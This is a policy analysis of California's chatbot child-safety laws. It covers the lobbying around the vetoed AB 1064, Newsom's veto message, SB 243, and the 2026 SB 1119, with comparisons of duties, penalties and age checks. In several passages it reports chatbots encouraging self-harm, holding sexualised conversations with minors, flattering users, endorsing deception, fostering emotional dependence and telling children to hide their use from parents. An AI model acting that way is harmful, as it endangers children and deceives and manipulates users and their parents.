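| American Innovators Network | Opposed | $40,000 |
| Common Sense Media | Sponsor | Over $94,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | Supported | $1,500 |

The four opponents together spent about five times as much on lobbying as the two supporters. These totals cover every bill each group worked on, because California does not require lobbyists' employers to report spending by bill, as LAist's *Lobbying activity this past summer* explains. They also stop in June, before the most intense lobbying.

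Google spent over $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025 and Meta nearly $5 million, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026). Both listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on, and both increased their spending sharply in the second half of the year. Bauer-Kahan said that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session to fight her. The Daily Journal thought the totals gave her claim some support, but it could not verify the claim.

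The opponents also bought advertisements. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, spent over $50,000 in three months on Facebook and Instagram advertisements about California politics. More than two dozen of these targeted AB 1064, with warnings that it would "hurt classrooms". TechNet spent about $10,000 on advertisements against the bill.

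Supporters relied more on the number and standing of their allies. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) reported that by 22 September nearly 70 organisations wanted Newsom to sign, including the state's Catholic conference and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office would have enforced the bill, called it a "much needed first step". The governor's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, appeared with Bauer-Kahan at an August event on children's online safety and called regulation "essential", though her reported remarks did not mention AB 1064.

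SB 243 had meanwhile become the industry's preferred alternative. Bauer-Kahan and SB 243's author, Steve Padilla, supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both. But late amendments to SB 243 removed independent audits and exempted some video games and smart speakers. Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight and the paediatricians then withdrew their support, while CCIA and the Chamber of Progress came to favour the bill. The American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both bills.

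### The veto message

In his veto message of 13 October, Newsom wrote of "a handful of disturbing instances" of chatbots' behaviour, called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent", and said he strongly supported Bauer-Kahan's goal. But he objected that the restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI.

Newsom's claim that the bill "may" lead to a ban is defensible, since a strict reading of the test could have led companies to exclude minors. But he did not say which provision caused the problem, and he did not discuss the bill's exclusions or the possibility of a children's version without companion features. Later in the message he wrote of "preventing their use of these tools altogether", as if the ban were certain. His lack of detail also made it harder to write a replacement bill. Weiss told Axios that supporters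 needed a better understanding of the governor's concerns.

Newsom also argued that adolescents must learn to use AI safely, which includes understanding how it works and checking its output for bias and misinformation. This argument depends on the claim about a ban. Minors would have had little chance to practise before adulthood if they had lost general-purpose chatbots altogether. But if they had kept versions without companion features, schools could still have taught everything on Newsom's list, since pupils can learn to spot misinformation without a chatbot that remembers their confidences and asks about their feelings.

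Newsom closed his veto message by promising to work with legislators the following year on a bill that would build on SB 243, which he had just signed.

### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies, with exceptions, to AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled, and must warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law sets no civil penalty for the Attorney General to seek.

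Newsom's message gave a more generous account of several provisions than the statute supports:

| Subject | Newsom's description | The statute |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Platforms must have protocols to detect, remove and respond to users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. | Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing such content, including referrals to crisis services. |
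| Reporting | Platforms must report on these protocols to the Department of Public Health. | Annual reports to the department's Office of Suicide Prevention begin on 1 July 2027. |
| Notices | Operators must tell minors that they are talking to AI and remind them to take breaks. | This applies only to users the operator knows are minors. Reminders must appear at least every three hours by default. |
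| Sexual content | Operators must "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material". | For known minors, operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent sexually explicit images and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. |

The difference matters most for sexual content. This clause would not apply to a chatbot that held an erotic written conversation with a 14-year-old, as long as it produced no images and did not directly tell him to do anything sexual. Megan Garcia's lawsuit alleges sexualised conversations broadly like this, and AB 1064 would have covered them. The Office of the Governor of California's press release that day, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025), was closer to the statute, describing a rule against minors viewing sexually explicit images.

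SB 243 also has no specific rules on chatbots encouraging drug use, disordered eating or violence towards others, or on sycophancy. Newsom also signed AB 489, which bars chatbots from presenting themselves as health care professionals and so overlaps with AB 1064's item on therapy. Newsom could fairly call SB 243 a start, but it does much less for children than AB 1064 would have done.

### The charge that Newsom yielded to the industry

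Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that Bauer-Kahan accused Newsom of choosing to "side with Big Tech" over bereaved families. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

Some circumstantial evidence supports the charge. Newsom's reasons closely matched the industry's, including the emphasis on education, and he signed the bill that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress preferred. Two people briefed on the matter told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the late amendments to SB 243. The companies also spent heavily, though it is unclear how much went toward AB 1064.

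However, Newsom also signed several measures that parts of the industry opposed. He signed AB 56, Bauer-Kahan's bill on warning labels for social media, and AB 1043, on age signals from devices and app stores, although NetChoice had asked him to veto both. He also signed SB 243, which the American Innovators Network opposed. His main objection to AB 1064 had some basis in the bill's wording, so he could have reached it without any pressure. The evidence shows that the industry had access to the governor's office and got the result it wanted on AB 1064, but it does not show that lobbying caused the veto.

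TechNet thanked Newsom and said the bill had threatened learning tools and "potentially life-saving medical treatments", although the final text covered only companion chatbots. OpenAI praised the signing of SB 243. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called that law "basically a Nothing Burger" and said his organisation would work on changes to AB 1064 that autumn and try to pass it in 2026. Bauer-Kahan told Axios she was open to talks with the administration about what it wanted in a new bill.

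## The 2026 law that followed, compared with the vetoed bill

After the veto, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on children and AI, which Californians could vote on if it gathered enough signatures. OpenAI had proposed a measure of its own. On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required age assurance and parental controls, and restricted emotional manipulation and advertising aimed at children. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* called the partnership a surprising turn, because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill backed by Common Sense Media.

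Other child-safety groups criticised the measure. On 18 March, a coalition published an open letter headed "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the coalition criticised both the measure and how its backers had proposed it. Children Now, an advocacy group, wrote that the measure had "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold.

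The work moved to two parallel bills built on the measure's framework, SB 1119 by Padilla and AB 2023 by Wicks and Bauer-Kahan. James Steyer welcomed the proposals on 26 March in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). Committees approved both bills in April, according to *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026), from Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's office. SB 1119 became the law.

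OpenAI negotiated directly with the three legislators. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. On 28 August, three days before the final votes, legislators narrowed families' right to sue, according to a Politico report relayed in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Altman had reportedly tried to reach Newsom that week, but a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. It is unclear whether OpenAI played any part in the amendment.

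The Assembly passed SB 1119 by 64 votes to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and the Senate gave final approval on 31 August by 39 to 0. Kate Sanchez, one of the Republicans who had come to support AB 1064 in 2025, was a coauthor. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. Its official short title is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

### From "foreseeably capable" to "reasonable measures"

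AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. SB 1119, as enacted, allows operators to offer children one if they take "reasonable measures to prevent" 14 kinds of behaviour and meet a set of design requirements.

SB 1119's wording removes the problem with rare failures. On a strict reading of AB 1064, a chatbot that encouraged self-harm once in a million conversations would have failed the bill's test. Under SB 1119, a court would examine the operator's precautions, so one harmful reply would not prove a violation if the operator had tested the chatbot, fixed the weaknesses it found and monitored the results. An operator with no safeguards would break the law even if every conversation went well.

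SB 1119 also gives operators more reason to look for failures than AB 1064 would have. Under AB 1064, the Attorney General could have used an operator's own test results against it. SB 1119 requires a risk assessment before release, and an operator that finds a problem and deals with it has evidence that it acted reasonably, so the results would hurt it mainly if it did nothing.

SB 1119 does not define "reasonable measures". A court would probably compare the operator's safeguards with its competitors' and with the risks the operator had identified, so the standard could rise as safeguards improve or stay low if the whole industry is careless.

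| Subject | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 1119 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Has three features: memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs |
| Flattery | Putting validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety | "Excessive praise or flattery" out of proportion to the context |
| Therapy | Allowed only if a licensed or credentialed professional directly supervises it | No attempt to diagnose or treat, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device |
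| Sexual content | Erotic or sexually explicit interactions | Obscene matter, sexual abuse material and expressions of romantic interest in the child |
| Users of unknown age | From 2027, the operator bears the risk unless it has reasonably determined that the user is an adult | The operator must determine age or protect every user as a child |
| Civil penalties | $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |
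| Families' lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages, with no mention of punitive damages |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 |

### Products and behaviours covered

SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. TechNet told the committee that this definition covers general-purpose systems, and Eichen and Leong (2026), two lawyers at ZwillGen, write in *Adam's Law* that they expect it to cover at least some of them. The definition is probably broader than AB 1064's, because a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs qualifies even if it never asks an unprompted emotional question.

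Switching off memory would also be less likely to take a chatbot outside the law. SB 1119 requires operators to disable memory for children by default, which would make little sense if a chatbot without memory were no longer a companion chatbot. However, SB 243's definition excludes some video game characters and standalone voice assistants, which AB 1064 did not exempt by name. SB 1119 also exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and employers that offer one only to staff.

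SB 1119's rule on flattery is much narrower than AB 1064's. Telling a seven-year-old that Santa is real is not praise, so the industry's best example against the old wording no longer applies. But much harmful sycophancy involves no praise either. Cheng and colleagues measured how often AI endorsed users' bad behaviour, and a chatbot can use a neutral tone to endorse a plan to deceive a friend. SB 1119 would cover that reply only if it fell under another item, such as causing severe emotional harm to others.

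Legislators settled on this wording late. The June draft barred "excessively sycophantic" responses, which it defined by their effect on the user's autonomy. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) called the term pejorative and asked for a rule against specific conduct. The American Innovators Network thought the term was too vague to follow. The final wording is easier to apply, but it leaves out most of what researchers mean by sycophancy.

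A therapy chatbot could have satisfied AB 1064 if a psychologist directly supervised it. That supervision is not enough under SB 1119, whose exemption applies only to chatbots designed for diagnosis or treatment and regulated under federal medical device and health privacy law. SB 1119 also covers physical health, so an operator must consider how its chatbot answers a child who describes a rash.

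SB 1119's sexual content rule uses the criminal law term "obscene matter," which covers only patently offensive sexual material without serious value, so some erotic writing falls outside it. The separate item on romantic interest would cover a chatbot that courts a 14-year-old, as Megan Garcia alleged happened to her son. An explicit story about two invented characters might fall outside both items, though AB 1064 would have covered it. SB 1119 also omits AB 1064's general item on encouraging illegal activity, so advice to shoplift is not clearly covered.

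Several new items require operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious, encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, asking for gifts to keep the relationship going, or telling children to hide their chatbot use from parents. The committee quotes a December 2025 letter from 42 state attorneys general to AI companies, which includes parents' reports of that last behaviour.

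### Age checks and a gap in 2027

Under SB 1119, an operator must first try to use the age signal that phones and computers will send under AB 1043. If the signal does not establish the user's age, as may happen when someone uses a web browser, the operator must meet the standard in SB 976, the social media law from which AB 1064 took its age rule. Eichen and Leong write that proposed regulations under SB 976 would accept facial age estimation or government identification but not a user's own statement of age, so typing in a birth date would not be enough.

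An operator that prefers not to check ages can treat every user as a child. Adults would then have the same time limits as 12-year-olds until the operator actually knew they were adults. Few general-purpose services are likely to choose this option.

SB 1119 leaves a six-month gap in the special rules for known minors in California's companion chatbot laws. It repeals SB 243's version of these rules, including the break reminders and the measures against sexually explicit images, on 1 January 2027, but the replacements do not begin until 1 July. SB 243's suicide protocol and its notice to users who might mistake a chatbot for a person will continue. Legislators probably did not intend the gap, since every statement about the law describes it as adding protection.

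### Penalties and lawsuits

The new penalties are smaller and more predictable. In the earlier example of 10,000 children using an unlawful chatbot, AB 1064's penalty would have been $250 million if a court had counted each child as one violation. Under SB 1119, a judge could impose up to $50 million for one negligent violation affecting all 10,000, and up to $150 million for an intentional one.

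The maximum penalty is somewhat uncertain because the law does not define an "affected child". If the term covers only children who received a harmful reply, and 20 children did, the maximum for one negligent violation falls to $100,000. An operator that breached several duties could also face a separate penalty for each.

AB 1064 would have let only the Attorney General enforce it, while SB 1119 also lets other public prosecutors, such as district attorneys, bring cases. The office that brings a case generally keeps the penalty, which gives local prosecutors a financial reason to sue.

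SB 1119 gives families a weaker position than AB 1064 would have. They can sue only over the crisis protocol, usage safeguards, default settings, AI notices and listed behaviours. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", and financial harm must exceed $1,000. The June draft allowed punitive damages, but the final text omits them. Families may still seek punitive damages under other law, because SB 1119 leaves existing claims in place.

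SB 1119 gives the weakest protection to children who get past an operator's ban on minors, because most of its duties apply only to operators that allow children. If a 14-year-old got past a careless age check, a prosecutor could sue over the check, but her family apparently could not sue under SB 1119 for what the chatbot then said to her. AB 1064 would have let them sue in 2027 unless the operator had reasonably determined that she was an adult.

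### What SB 1119 adds

AB 1064 was a prohibition with penalties attached. SB 1119 also regulates how operators design, test and supervise their products.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risk to children of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe its methods, justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks, and take and document steps to reduce the risks. It must also publish a child safety policy.

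By default, the law limits a child to one hour of chatting at a stretch and two hours a day, and requires push notifications to be off. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a 17-year-old whose parents never link one is held to two hours a day, even for schoolwork. The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots one operator controls, but a child who reaches it could switch to another company's chatbot. Operators must also let parents block access entirely for children under 16.

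The 2026 law bars chatbots from carrying information from earlier conversations into later ones by default. For users aged 16 and 17, it appears to let an operator turn memory on if the operator has effective guardrails to keep its safety measures from degrading. OpenAI, which had a clear interest in this exception, argued in a letter to Newsom on 28 August that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and support learning over time (OpenAI, 2026). AB 1064's findings treated memory and long conversations mainly as sources of danger.

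**Crisis protocols.** Operators must refer children to crisis services. When an operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it can either tell a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, overstates the rule by saying that operators would have to alert parents. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would help a family like the Raines prove what a chatbot had written.

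**Advertising and data.** Operators may not sell children's personal information or use what a child reveals in a chat to target advertising. They may still show labelled advertisements based on the child's age, rough location, device or any interest in a product that the child expresses in that session.

**Audits.** Existing products need an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. Operators must give the Attorney General a summary and publish a shorter one. The full report stays confidential, and the Attorney General can obtain it only for cause. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, but they must still carry out risk assessments. The exemption probably covers many small makers of dedicated companion apps. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a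 separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect. The timetable and exemption are the same in both.

### Reactions to the final text

OpenAI "strongly" supported the bill. It had already adopted much of what the law requires. Its published rules for users under 18 prohibit romance, encouragement of emotional dependence and claims to be human or sentient. But O'Leary (2026) wrote in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that further study could "help improve key provisions", so the company may seek changes later.

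The trade associations' recorded objections concern earlier drafts. In April, CalChamber (2026) and its allies called SB 1119 "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. By July they were objecting to annual audits, punitive damages and the definition of sycophancy, and the final text changed all three. It also repealed SB 243's rules for minors, which partly addressed TechNet's complaint that operators would face two overlapping sets of duties. But the final law kept the time limits, the audits themselves and a definition of psychological harm that the coalition considered almost impossible to apply.

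Child-safety groups had been divided over the June draft. Common Sense Media, Children Now and Encode supported it, but the last two wanted it strengthened. A teachers' union, CFT, asked for a clear ban on simulating intimacy, affection or friendship with children. Legislators partly met this request by adding the items on romantic interest, emotional reliance and claims of a special relationship with the child, but they did not ban simulated friendship. They also removed a plan to give researchers access to anonymised audit data. Adam Raine's parents called the final bill "a serious and much needed step forward".

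### Newsom's objection and the companies' choices

SB 1119 meets Newsom's objection that AB 1064 might lead to a total ban on minors' use by changing the operator's duty. It does little to narrow the range of products covered, and it includes general-purpose chatbots at least as clearly as AB 1064 did. Operators now have a lawful way to serve minors even though their chatbots will sometimes fail. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August suggests that at least one major company intends to keep minors as users.

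Legislators could have made that change to AB 1064 by replacing a few words. Avoiding a ban did not require the time limits, audits and parental controls. The two-hour default restricts educational use more directly than anything in AB 1064, so it fits poorly with Newsom's argument that adolescents need to learn to use AI.

SB 1119 also leaves companies a reason to exclude minors. Eichen and Leong explain that an operator that excludes them must check ages and publish how it does so, but avoids most of the other duties. Forlini reported that Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, had negotiated its way out of the law. That overstates the exemption, since the age-check duties still apply. A startup that earns little from teenagers may well decide that serving them is not worth the cost of the other duties.

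Character.AI had made that choice in October 2025, without AB 1064 and after several lawsuits. Other companies continued to serve minors but added controls. Four days after the veto, Meta described parental controls for its AI characters, and the committee later listed chat summaries and daily time limits among Meta's measures. Besides its parental controls, OpenAI added a system that estimates users' ages. Snap blocked drug-related keywords, and Google tightened its content rules for teenagers using Gemini. Lawsuits and the prospect of new legislation probably both contributed to these changes. The changes show that companies could do much of what legislators wanted while still serving minors, but companies can withdraw voluntary safeguards at any time.

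### New York's bill and the lawsuits of autumn 2026

New York followed AB 1064's approach more directly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes that state's S. 9051 as building on AB 1064's language. Common Sense Media (2026) welcomed the New York legislature's approval of a chatbot bill on 5 June, which appears to be the same measure that Bot Mutiny describes as law. Two California groups, Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute, said they would support SB 1119 only if it borrowed from the New York bill.

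Technology companies went to court that autumn over California laws other than SB 1119. In early November, Meta, Google and TikTok filed three suits against AB 1709, which restricts "addictive" social media features for users under 16 (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). NetChoice is challenging a law on mental health warnings for social media, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

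The companies argue that AB 1709 makes the state an editor of online speech, and the same argument could be used against SB 1119's list of chatbot behaviours. To answer it, committee staff cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that First Amendment protection may weaken as an AI system's output becomes less connected to a human's choices. They acknowledged that some developers carefully shape a model's answers to express their own views, which brings the output closer to protected speech. Like AB 1064, SB 1119 has a severability clause.
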